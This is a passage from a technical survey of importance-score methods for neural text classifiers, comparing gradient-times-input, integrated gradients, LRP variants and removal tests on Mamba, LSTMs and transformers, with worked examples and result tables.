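$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

In Mamba, the layer computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input, so $A_t$ works much like a forget gate.

These models show both mixing and fading. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that if the entries of $A_t$ lie between 0 and 1, the influence of one token on a later output shrinks at least exponentially with the distance between them. The rate depends on the largest entry and is slow when that entry is close to 1. In Mamba models of several sizes, this influence, measured by the absolute gradient, declined exponentially with distance before and throughout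 training. They also prove, under mild conditions, that the memory states within a text differ from each other less than the inputs to the memory do. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, the vectors at different positions grew more alike in deeper layers, and did so faster than in a transformer of the same size.

Here the fading gradient largely matches how little the model relies on early tokens. Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers that read the pixels as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Noise on the last 32 tokens lowered Mamba's accuracy from 67% to 13%, close to chance for ten classes, while noise on the first 32 lowered it only to 66%. A heat map that gave the first pixels almost no importance would therefore have been accurate. For a transformer on the same task, noise at the start lowered accuracy more than noise at the end.

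Gradient-times-input still does very badly on Mamba. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) traces this to a failure of conservation, the property that the scores add up to the output. One cause is that Mamba multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For example, if $y = 2x \cdot 3x$, then at $x = 1$ the output is 6 but the slope is 12, so gradient-times-input gives a score of 12, twice the output. Conservation also fails because $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, and because of Mamba's activation function.

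Their method, MambaLRP, is gradient-times-input with a few changes to how the gradient is computed. It treats $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants and halves the credit at each multiplication. They tested it by deleting tokens from least to most important, then in the reverse order, and taking the difference between the areas under the two curves of the model's logit. A larger difference means a more faithful ranking, and a random ranking scores about zero.

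| Method | SST-2, 130M parameters | SST-2, 2.8B | Medical biographies, 130M | Medical biographies, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.20 | −1.43 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.38 | −0.68 | 1.66 | −1.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.32 | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| MambaLRP | 1.98 | 1.16 | 3.91 | 7.08 |

SmoothGrad went from clearly better than chance to worse than chance as the model grew, so results can differ even with the same architecture and task. *LaTIM* (2025) breaks Mamba's computation down further, into each token's contribution to each other token, and also covers the newer Mamba-2. Later methods such as *READ* (2026) and *MambaLIFT* (2026) deal with video and images rather than text.

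Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also removed their changes one at a time. On SST-2, the score fell from 1.98 to 0.58 when they stopped treating $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, but only to 1.72 without the halving rule. Treating $A_t$ as a constant doesn't remove the fading, because the gradient is still multiplied by $A_t$ at every step. On these short sentences, the main problem was therefore the extra slope through the quantities that control the memory, rather than the loss of gradient with distance. On longer inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, MambaLRP gave most of its highest scores to the last few tokens, but some went to tokens thousands of positions back.

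Arras and colleagues use a similar rule for LSTMs. When a gate multiplies a signal, their version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives all the credit to the signal and none to the gate. They reason that gates control the flow of information but are not information. The rule is reasonable when a gate lets a word through, but it would give no credit to the "a" in Hao's "accb" example, which matters only because it opens a gate for the "b".

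## Transformers: attention, layer normalisation and residual connections

A transformer has no running state, so a gradient doesn't pass back through one word after another. But its attention weights multiply vectors much as an LSTM's gates do, and its layer normalisation divides them by a number that depends on the vectors themselves. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) showed that both operations break conservation, so that gradient-times-input scores no longer add up to the output. Layer normalisation breaks it more severely, which may also explain why gradient-times-input did so badly on BERT.

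### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the entries of a vector and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The vector (15, 9, 7, 1) has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 5, so the result is (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4). Doubling the vector to (30, 18, 14, 2) doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so the result stays the same.

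If the model's output is the first entry of the result, 1.4, its gradient with respect to the four inputs is (0.052, −0.064, −0.036, 0.048). Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 0.78, −0.576, −0.252 and 0.048, which add up to zero. The sum has to be zero because it is the slope of the output as the whole vector grows or shrinks, and scaling the vector up or down doesn't change the output.

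Ali and colleagues write $\mathcal{R}$ for the gradient-times-input score of a number inside the network and prove that

$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i \mathcal{R}(y_i)$$

With a variance of 25 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, only 0.00004% of the score passes through the layer.

They fix this by treating the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example, the denominator stays at 5, so the gradient becomes (0.15, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05). The scores are then 2.25, −0.45, −0.35 and −0.05, which add up to 1.4.

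The repair also changes how importance is divided among sources when a vector is a sum, as it is throughout a transformer. Suppose one source contributed (12, 4, 3, 1) to the vector and another contributed (3, 5, 4, 0). Plain gradient-times-input gives them scores of 0.31 and −0.31, while the repaired version gives them 1.4 and 0. Removing the first source would lower the output from 1.4 to 0, so its repaired score is right. Removing the second would raise the output to 1.67, because the remaining vector has a smaller denominator, so the plain score is closer to the second source's actual effect.

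In general, a source's plain score is its repaired score minus a fraction of the output. That fraction is the source's share of the vector's squared length after centring (0.78 and 0.22 in the example). A source that supplies nearly all of the vector and nearly all of the output therefore gets a plain score near zero, which makes the plain score poorly suited to finding shortcuts.

### Attention heads and the results of the repair

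An attention head computes $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, x_i$. The weights $p_{ij}$ come from a softmax over matching scores $q_{ij}$, which compare each token $x_i$ with the token $x'_j$ that is collecting information (the query). Each token therefore affects the result both directly and through the weights. Let $R_{\text{in}}$ be the total gradient-times-input score of everything that enters the head (the tokens it reads and the queries), and $R_{\text{out}}$ the total score of its outputs. Ali and colleagues show that

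$$R_{\text{in}} - R_{\text{out}} = 2\sum_j \nabla_{y_j} f \cdot \text{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)$$

where the covariance treats the attention weights as probabilities. The difference is zero only if the matching scores are unrelated to the content that the head passes on (or the output doesn't depend on the related part). This is unlikely, since the head computes the matching scores from that content.

For example, suppose an attention head reads two tokens with values 1 and −1, the query is 1, and each token's matching score is its value times the query. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.76. Gradient-times-input gives the tokens 1.09 and 0.09 and the query 0.42, for a total of 1.60, which is more than the output. Ali and colleagues correct this by treating the attention weights as constants too, which gives the tokens 0.88 and −0.12 and the query 0. These scores add up to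 0.76, as conservation requires. But zeroing the first token lowers the output by 1.03 and zeroing the second lowers it by 0.03, and the original gradient-times-input scores are closer to both figures. Restoring conservation therefore doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the effect of removing a token.

Gradient-times-input can be modified with a few lines of code that stop the gradient at the attention weights and the layer normalisation denominators. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. On SST-2 sentences, the modified version took 0.012 seconds per example, compared with 0.017 for the plain version.

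Ali and colleagues tested the repair by starting with a text of only "unknown" tokens and restoring the real tokens in order, from the highest score to the lowest. If the ranking is faithful, the probability of the correct class should rise quickly, so a larger area under the probability curve is better.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion in tweets | Hate in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .664 | .673 | .516 | .640 |
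| Attention rollout | .713 | .738 | .554 | .659 |
| Attention combined with gradients (GAE) | .821 | .872 | .675 | .762 |
| Gradient-times-input | .847 | .920 | .652 | .772 |
| Attention weights constant | .855 | .911 | .675 | .797 |
| Normalising factor constant | .907 | .935 | .735 | .829 |
| Both constant | .908 | .939 | .750 | .838 |

Almost all of the improvement on SST-2 came from layer normalisation. Holding only the attention weights constant made the IMDB result slightly worse.

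On all seven text datasets that Ali and colleagues tested, plain gradient-times-input still did better than the scores based on attention alone, such as attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together. Gradient-times-input also beat GAE on five of the seven. So its scores can be useful for ranking words even when their sum is wrong. The transformers tested used BERT's pretrained embeddings and reached accuracies of 81.3% on SST-2 and 88.1% on IMDB, well below those of a fully fine-tuned BERT, so the result may not carry over to stronger models.

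### A possible explanation for BERT's results

For BERT, Bastings and colleagues found that gradient-times-input often missed shortcuts that the gradient norm found. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient-times-input. Scale invariance could explain both results, but this is an inference from the architecture that neither they nor Ali and colleagues tested.

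For each token, BERT adds together a word embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding (which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second text). It normalises the sum before the first layer. Call this sum $s_i$. Multiplying every $s_i$ by the same positive number $\alpha$ then leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. It follows that

$$s_i \cdot \nabla_{s_i} f(s) \approx 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla f(\alpha s) \approx \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \nabla f(s)$$

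The first result holds for each token separately because BERT normalises each token's vector on its own, so every token's gradient-times-input score should be near zero. The second result means that the gradient points in the same direction all along the path from zero to the real input, so integrated gradients with $m$ steps is about $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$ times gradient-times-input (5.2 times for 100 steps). The scores that remain because of $\epsilon$ are nearly proportional across the two measures, so both should rank the tokens alike. The gradient norm needn't be near zero, because a gradient can be perpendicular to the embedding and still be large.

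Some details of Bastings and colleagues' results fit this account. With the zero baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit made no difference for BERT. It did make a difference for the LSTM, which has no layer normalisation, and for BERT with a mask-token baseline. If the output stays constant along the path from zero, the slope of the sigmoid does too, so switching to probabilities can't change the ranking.

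The mean ranks also suggest that the main problem was the sign. On IMDB, gradient-times-input ranked the lone shortcut token first in 59% of reviews, but the token's mean rank was 106. Its average rank in the other 41% must therefore have been about 257, close to last for reviews of this length. The token almost always had an extreme score, but often a negative one, as would be expected if the meaningful part of the score had cancelled and left a remainder with an arbitrary sign.

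Versions of gradient-times-input that prevent this cancellation work better. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, multiplied each entry of BERT's gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and averaged the absolute values. They then removed the top-scored tokens and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell, a score called comprehensiveness. On SST-2, this version scored .207 and the gradient norm scored .204. On IMDB, the scores were .213 and .192. In Atanasova and colleagues' results for BERT, taking the L2 norm of the products worked far better than averaging them with their signs.

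This explanation depends on which vector the software scores. Bastings and colleagues multiply the gradient by the "input word embedding" and don't mention the position and segment embeddings. If they scored only the word embedding, scaling it would change its proportion to the other two, so the output could change. Scale invariance would then make the word's score equal in size and opposite in sign to the combined score of its position and segment, but it would not explain why integrated gradients gave the same results. The match between the two methods therefore suggests that they scaled the sum of all three embeddings, although their wording suggests that they used only the word embedding.

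This could also help explain why Madsen and colleagues got different results for the two methods on RoBERTa, which normalises its embeddings in the same way. They differentiated with respect to the vector that marks which word is present, so their path from zero scaled the word embedding but not the position embedding. A simple test would be to shrink BERT's embeddings towards zero, once with the position embeddings and once without, and see whether the output changes.

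### Residual connections

Bastings and colleagues offer a different hypothesis, that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy than an LSTM's. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the layer computes $x + F(x)$ and its slope is $1 + F'(x)$. BERT has 12 layers with two such additions each. If every block had a slope of 0.1, a signal that passed through all 24 blocks without residual connections would shrink to $10^{-24}$ of its size. With them, the overall slope is $1.1^{24}$, or about 10. (The layer normalisation after each addition changes these figures in a real BERT.)

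A less noisy gradient could be why the gradient norm worked so well, but it can't by itself explain the reversal between BERT and the LSTM. It should help both measures, since both use the same gradient, yet gradient-times-input got worse. Layer normalisation would explain that decline, because it cancels the product without necessarily reducing the gradient norm.

Bastings and colleagues did not test their hypothesis, nor did Ali, Ferrando and their colleagues in later work on transformers. A proper test would require training otherwise similar networks with stronger and weaker residual connections and different placements of layer normalisation, then comparing the gradient norm's precision on planted shortcuts. BERT normalises after each addition, so even the direct route through the residual connections passes through every normalisation. GPT-2 and Llama normalise the input to each block,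 leaving the direct route untouched until a final normalisation. Results from BERT are therefore a poor guide to these models.

### How much transformers mix information

Attention mixes information from different positions in every layer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT on 408 sentence pairs, averaging 58 tokens per pair. They computed the gradient of each internal vector with respect to every input token, then divided each gradient's norm by the sum of the norms for that vector. The token at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

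A share of 10.7% is still about six times what each of 58 equal contributors would have. In the last two layers, the token at the same position was the largest single contributor for 70% of vectors. A linear mapping, followed by a search for the closest match in the same text, also recovered the original token from its final vector 93% of the time. So an internal vector can hold enough information to identify its word even when most of its sensitivity is to other words.

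As in LSTMs, this mixing is a problem for attention heat maps but not for gradients at the embeddings. Brunner and colleagues also found that when a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same output. This problem gets worse as the text gets longer. When they removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, BERT's middle layers no longer showed a peak in attention to the token that separates the two sentences.

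Ferrando and colleagues tried to trace the mixing directly, without gradients. Their method, ALTI, writes the output of each attention block as a sum of one vector per input position, with the residual connection counted as part of the position's own vector. Like Ali and colleagues' repair, it takes the attention weights and the normalising factor as they are. If $T_i(x_j)$ is the part of output $y_i$ that comes from position $j$, its contribution is

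$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\big)}$$

Each part of a vector gets a high score if it is close to the whole vector. Multiplying the matrices of these scores across layers traces each final vector back to the input tokens.

ALTI is an exception to the rule that the best method changes with the model and task. It had the highest comprehensiveness in every setting that Ferrando and colleagues report, which included BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller relative of BERT. On BERT, it scored .317 on SST-2 and .255 on the longer reviews of Yelp, compared with .223 and .111 for integrated gradients (with an L2 norm and a mask-token baseline) and .204 and .083 for the gradient norm. Attention rollout scored only .074 and .076. Rollout gives the residual connection and the attention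 weights equal influence in every layer, although earlier studies of BERT had found that the residual connection matters more.

ALTI stops before the final classifier, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against a class. In a model with several labels, every label would get the same heat map. ALTI also measures only how much each word contributes to the classifier's input vector, and the classifier can ignore part of that vector.

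### How softmax can hide a word's effect

A word can affect an attention head through the information the head copies from it and through the amount of attention it attracts. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that gradients can miss the second effect when several words carry the same information.

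Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. In a film review, the first two positions could hold "superb" and "wonderful". The head's output is 1. If we suppress the first position's matching score, the softmax moves its weight to the second, and the output is still 1. The output falls only if we suppress both scores. Edin and colleagues call this compensation **attention self-repair**.

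The gradient vanishes for the same reason. With a single query, let $q_j$ be the matching scores, $p_j$ the attention weights and $g_j$ the slope of the output with respect to each weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial q_j} = p_j \sum_{k \neq j} p_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If all the positions with substantial weight have equal slopes, the differences between those slopes are zero and only positions with tiny weights contribute. This is because raising one position's matching score increases its weight but takes the same amount in total from other positions that are just as useful.

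Edin and colleagues found cases in every input they examined where suppressing the two largest attention scores together had a bigger effect than the sum of suppressing each alone. The average number of cases per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and dataset. Their method, GIM, makes the softmax flatter during the backward pass, so that positions with less weight count for more. It also holds the normalising factor in layer normalisation constant. Like MambaLRP, it halves the credit where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

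The GIM evaluation covered seven chat models and six datasets. The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that, unlike Ali and colleagues' rule, also passes relevance back through the attention weights. AttnLRP was not available for Gemma.

| Model | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
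| Gemma 2 2B | .15 | .60 | – | .60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .04 | .38 | – | .44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | .34 | .28 | .69 | .71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .51 | .69 | .76 | .78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .34 | .41 | .72 | .71 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | .42 | .00 | .78 | .83 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | .52 | .58 | .77 | .76 |

Across the Llama and Qwen models, integrated gradients scored between .00 and .69, while AttnLRP scored between .69 and .78 and GIM between .71 and .83. This suggests that much of the variation between these models comes from how a method handles particular components. Some variation remains even with GIM, which scored only .44 on the larger Gemma model.

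The softmax correction seems to contribute the least. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, GIM's comprehensiveness for Llama 3.2 1B was .69. When Edin and colleagues removed the softmax correction, it fell only to .68, compared with .45 without the halving rule and .36 when they let the normalising factor vary again. A word also affects the output in ways that don't depend on the matching scores, so hiding its effect on those scores need not change its total importance score much.

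The best combination of corrections also depends on the model. Dropping the softmax correction raised comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and lowered it on five of the six for Qwen 2.5 3B. For the 3B model, letting the normalising factor vary didn't lower comprehensiveness on any dataset and raised it on film reviews from .76 to .88. But the same change worsened results on five datasets in a second test, which checks whether the top-scored tokens alone preserve the prediction. Edin and colleagues chose how much to flatten the softmax by testing Gemma 2 2B on two of the six datasets, which may partly explain why the setting doesn't suit every model.

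Researchers also use these corrected gradients to find which internal components produce a behaviour. *Matryoshka attribution* finds that training a mask works better than GIM, AttnLRP and the other gradient methods it tests, but it ranks components rather than scoring words.

### Which repair best matches removal

Ali and colleagues give attention weights no credit, while AttnLRP splits the credit equally between the weights and the value vectors they multiply, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested which rule better predicts the effect of removing one token from BERT's input. The study masked each token in turn, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated these changes with each method's scores.

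On SST, the correlation was .52 for Ali and colleagues' rule and .22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, the two were almost equal, at .26 and .25. Integrated gradients had correlations of −.05 and .00, so its scores gave practically no information about the effect of removing a single token. You and colleagues also switched from AttnLRP to the simpler rule in one layer at a time. The switch helped most in the middle and later layers, with a peak at layer 10 on SST.

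They also found a weakness in how AttnLRP treats products. Suppose the output is $x_1 x_2 x_3$ and the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network first computes $x_1 x_2$ and then multiplies by $x_3$, splitting the credit equally at each step gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it first computes $x_2 x_3$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Yet setting any one input to zero would reduce the output to zero. Two networks that compute the same function can get different scores, which can't happen with integrated gradients.

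You et al. conclude that passing credit through the softmax is a major source of error, while Edin et al. object that ignoring this route discards important information. These positions are compatible because the two groups want scores to predict different things. You et al. compare scores with the effect of removing one token at a time. Edin et al. designed GIM to estimate the effect of suppressing several attention scores at once, and they say the right choice of method depends on which effect one wants to measure.

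You et al. also deleted tokens cumulatively, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, and compared the areas under the two curves. A larger gap means the ranking separates important tokens from unimportant ones more clearly. On IMDB, the gap was 6.75 for Ali et al.'s rule and 6.36 for AttnLRP, but only 3.14 when they ranked tokens by the measured effect of removing each one alone. On the short sentences of SST, the gaps were close, at 0.79, 0.83 and 0.78 respectively. The single-removal ranking probably does worse on IMDB because long reviews repeat their evidence, so removing one word at a time understates each word's importance.

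## How the task spreads evidence over the text

You et al. ranked words by the effect of removing each one alone, which worked well on single sentences from film reviews but poorly on whole reviews. Both tests used BERT, so the architecture can't explain the difference. A text can support a label through one decisive word, several words that repeat the same evidence, words that matter only in combination, or word order. Importance measures respond differently to these patterns, which could explain why their faithfulness changes with the task.

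### The patterns in two words

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 1 when its word is present and 0 when it is absent. The table shows the scores of the two words when both are present, with the empty text as the baseline for integrated gradients. The plain gradient equals gradient-times-input here because both inputs are 1.

| Pattern | Output | Gradient-times-input | Removal effect | Integrated gradients |
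|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive word | $x_1$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Either word suffices | $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both words needed | $x_1x_2$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

When either word is enough, the slope for $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, which is 0 because $x_2 = 1$. Removing one word also changes nothing, although removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. When both words are needed, the slope for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is 1, and removing either word lowers the output by 1. The two scores then add up to twice the output. Integrated gradients raises both words together from 0 to 1. The slope along this path is $1 - \alpha$ when either word is enough and $\alpha$ when both are needed, and it averages 0.5 in both cases.

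Redundancy distorts an importance ranking more than joint dependence does. Gradient-times-input gives two redundant words a score of 0 even when together they decide the output, so it can't distinguish them from a filler word with no influence. When both words are needed, they still score above the filler, and only the size of their scores is debatable.

The size of a word's score affects its rank when other words also contribute to the output. Suppose the output is $x_1x_2 + 0.8x_3$, where $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is removed. With all three words present, gradient-times-input and removal both give the first two words 1 each and the third 0.8, so they rank the third word last. Integrated gradients ranks it first, because it gives the first two words 0.5 each and the third 0.8. If the output is instead a product over $n$ words, so that all of them are needed, integrated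 gradients gives each word $1/n$, while gradient-times-input gives each word 1.

Integrated gradients also gives 0.5 to each word if the output is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. A developer therefore can't tell from its heat map whether deleting one word would remove none of the output, half of it or all of it. The mixed second derivative distinguishes these cases because it is −1 when either word suffices, 1 when both are needed and 0 when the words' contributions add up. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives to score tokens for models that generate text.

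However, the labelling rule isn't enough to predict these scores. A classifier with the logit $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ predicts the positive label when at least one word is present, and one with the logit $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ does so only when both are. Both logits are linear, so every measure in the table gives each word a score of 1. A task can therefore contain redundant evidence without making the gradient vanish.

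Negation is harder to reduce to a sum, and methods can give the negated word different but defensible scores. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ mark the presence of "good" and "not", and let the output be $x_1 - 2x_1x_2$, so that "good" scores 1, "not good" −1 and "not" alone 0. For "not good", removal and gradient-times-input both give "good" −1, since without it there is nothing to negate. Integrated gradients gives it 0. Arras and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to an LSTM and averaged the scores over 213 phrases of this kind. As evidence for the negative label, the negation scored 2.5 and the positive word −1.4, so the positive word counted against the label.

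### Redundancy in a known network and in real documents

Hao found these zero scores in a hand-built LSTM with counters. Given the string "aacb", the LSTM answers yes because an a comes before the b. Removal and gradient-times-input both gave the two a's scores of zero, because either a is enough for a yes. The single a in "acb" got a positive score. Hao doesn't report zeros for integrated gradients on "aacb", which fits the two-word example.

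Redundancy also affects removal scores on real documents. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, studied classifiers built from language models that answer multiple-choice questions about a document in one pass. They used 3,279 questions from seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting sentences or table rows. They deleted each sentence or row in turn and checked whether the deletion with the largest effect was of a marked one. They compared this deletion method with their own, a linear model that predicts removal effects from attention weights.

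Single removal was almost as good as the paper's method on questions where deleting one marked unit lowered the answer's probability by at least 0.05. It trailed by 1.2 points for the classifier Jeff-1.1-Large and by 4.6 points for Gemma-4-31B-it, the language model behind the classifier. On all other questions, it trailed by 20 to 30 points for Jeff-1.1-Large and by 34 to 42 points for Gemma-4-31B-it.

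Only some of those other questions show a failure of single removal. In one group, deleting any single marked unit didn't reach the threshold but deleting all of them did, as expected if the evidence was redundant or several small effects added up. In another, the document also contained the evidence outside the marked units. In the last, the model didn't need the document, so a removal effect near zero was faithful, but Cheng and colleagues still penalise it because they score agreement with human markings.

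Cheng and colleagues' results by dataset suggest that redundancy varies a lot between tasks. ContextCite works much like LIME but deletes whole units, so it can detect evidence that matters only after its duplicates are gone. For Jeff-1.1-Large on Evidence Inference, which asks about clinical trials, ContextCite ranked a marked unit first for 92.6% of questions, compared with 69.3% for single removal. On the short passages of MultiRC, the figures were 78.6% and 77.8%. Cheng and colleagues didn't test gradients, but the two-word example suggests that gradients at the full text would miss redundant evidence as single removal does.

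A document can also repeat evidence that the model ignores, and a faithful measure should give the unused words low scores, however informative they are. A test that retrains the model reveals redundancy in the data, but the original model may not use the repeated evidence. Madsen and colleagues found that redundancy mattered for the diabetes records, where the gradient norm looked faithful only when they recomputed the scores after each round of masking.

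### Adding and subtracting numbers

Arithmetic tasks are useful for studying the effect of order because the correct importance scores are known. Besides the 50 small LSTMs that add two numbers, Arras and colleagues trained another 50 to subtract the later number from the earlier one, which requires the network to keep track of which number came first. In both tasks, the correct score for each number is the number itself, except that the second number's sign is reversed in subtraction.

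The table gives two percentages for each method: the correlation of its scores with the two numbers, and the share of the total absolute score that went to the two relevant steps. Contextual decomposition splits the LSTM's computation into the part that comes from a chosen word and the part that comes from everything else.

| Method | Add: first number | Add: second number | Add: share | Subtract: first number | Subtract: second number | Subtract: share |
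|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Removal effect | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| LRP, no credit to gates | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| LRP, half the credit to gates | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |

Removal and contextual decomposition were almost perfect on addition but failed on subtraction, so even with the same architecture, a method's success can depend on whether order matters. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition failed because saturated gates made its linear approximation inaccurate. They think removal failed because the networks had always seen two relevant numbers in training and gave unreliable outputs when one was missing.

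That can't be the whole explanation for removal, because about three quarters of its total score went to steps that contained neither number. Zeroing one of those steps leaves both numbers in place but creates a step with two empty slots, and every step in training had exactly one filled slot. The networks may have responded to the unfamiliar empty step.

Gradient-times-input did well on both tasks, but the subtraction task is easier for it than it may seem, because once the positions are fixed, the output is a linear function, the first number minus the second. Arras and colleagues warn in their follow-up, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, that a method can pass the subtraction test and still be unsuitable for complex nonlinear predictions. They also found that LRP did worse on the arithmetic when the LSTM had more memory cells, possibly because such networks also use their gates to store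 the numbers.

The results on sentiment support the warning. Arras and colleagues deleted up to three of the highest-scoring words from SST sentences that an LSTM had classified correctly, and measured how much accuracy fell. On a scale where random deletion scores 0 and deletion by removal effect scores 100, gradient-times-input scored 66 and the squared gradient norm 35. LRP that gives gates no credit scored 97. Contextual decomposition scored 92, although it had failed on subtraction. A deletion test suits removal scores, but that doesn't explain why gradient-times-input scored so much lower than LRP when the two had been about equal on arithmetic.

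Per-word scores can't express word order. If "A before B" means one label and "B before A" means the other, a perfect heat map highlights A and B in both cases. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts. Their ordered-pair test therefore checks only whether a method finds the two tokens.

### Which tasks have which pattern

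Matching a dataset to a pattern usually requires guessing about the model, even where the structure of the task is known, so the faithfulness results cannot be reliably derived from the two-word table.

| Task | Likely pattern | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of long reviews | Several redundant words | Guess, with indirect support |
| Reviews with a rating such as "3 out of 10" | Words that count together and in order | Reliance on the rating shown for BERT |
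| Toxic comments | One decisive phrase | True of the labels, a guess about models |
| Inference over sentence pairs | Words that count together | Guess, and doubtful for the LSTM |
| Multi-step questions (bAbI-2 and bAbI-3) | Facts that count together | True of the task, a guess about models |
| Long medical records | Several redundant words | Supported for the diabetes data, a guess about models |

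Bastings and colleagues point out that one toxic phrase is enough to make a comment toxic, while the label of a film review depends on its dominant sentiment. But the shortcuts they planted in both datasets override the original evidence, so we can't tell from their scores whether this difference affects faithfulness. In a comment with two toxic phrases, each phrase would also be redundant, because the other is enough to make the comment toxic.

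The label for a sentence pair depends on how the sentences relate, but classifiers often use simple cues instead of combining evidence from both. For example, they may treat a negation word as a sign of contradiction. Madsen and colleagues' LSTM kept most of its accuracy on SNLI with one of the two sentences fully masked, so most of that accuracy didn't require comparing the sentences.

The patterns fit part of Madsen and colleagues' results for integrated gradients. Redundant evidence could explain why the method beat gradient-times-input on long reviews. Joint evidence could explain why it did worse on the bAbI tasks, since it divides the credit among facts that are all needed. The patterns don't fit the results on the diabetes records, which Madsen and colleagues describe as highly redundant. That redundancy should favour integrated gradients, yet the method did worst there.

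Joint dependence also fails to explain some results on planted shortcuts. In the two-word table, words that are both needed get equally high scores, but with two shortcut tokens, the LSTM's gradient norm often seemed to identify only one. The LSTM may use one token to open a gate for the other. If the gate then saturates, as in Hao's network, the token that opened it would score close to zero. Checking the gate values in those LSTMs would settle this. BERT's gradient norm stayed high for every type of shortcut, so how much the pattern of dependence matters seems to vary with the architecture.

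Text with a single decisive token should be the easiest case for every importance measure. Gradient-times-input missed such tokens in BERT, so the spread of the evidence can't have caused those failures.

### Text length

Longer texts make it harder for a measure to rank the decisive word first, even if its accuracy per word stays the same. Suppose each irrelevant word has a 1% chance of outscoring the decisive word, independently of the others. The decisive word then ranks first in 83% of 20-word texts ($0.99^{19}$) but only 14% of 200-word texts ($0.99^{199}$).

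Bastings and colleagues found that most methods did worse on longer inputs. Too few samples can cause part of this decline, as happened with LIME. With 100 altered copies of each text, LIME's precision for BERT on ordered pairs was .71 on the short reviews of SST2 and .44 on the long ones of IMDB. With 1,000 copies, it was .77 and .70, so most of the gap disappeared. Gradient-times-input on BERT was one exception to the general decline, since it found a lone shortcut token more often on IMDB than on SST2.

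Text length doesn't reliably predict faithfulness across tasks. For Madsen and colleagues' LSTM, the gradient norm did well on bAbI-3 but not on IMDB, whose texts are shorter. It also did well on the diabetes records but not on the anaemia records, which are about equally long. Across the three bAbI tasks, length rises with the number of facts needed, from 38 tokens to 96 to 308, while the LSTM's accuracy falls from 100% to 68% to 60%. The effects of length, joint evidence and a weaker model are therefore confounded in the bAbI results.

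Cheng and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they grouped questions from the same three datasets by the number of units in the document, which sometimes exceeded 1,000. The share of questions for which a marked unit ranked first declined only mildly with length, both for single removal and for their own method. In these datasets, the content of the extra text probably mattered more than its length.

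### Explaining generated text

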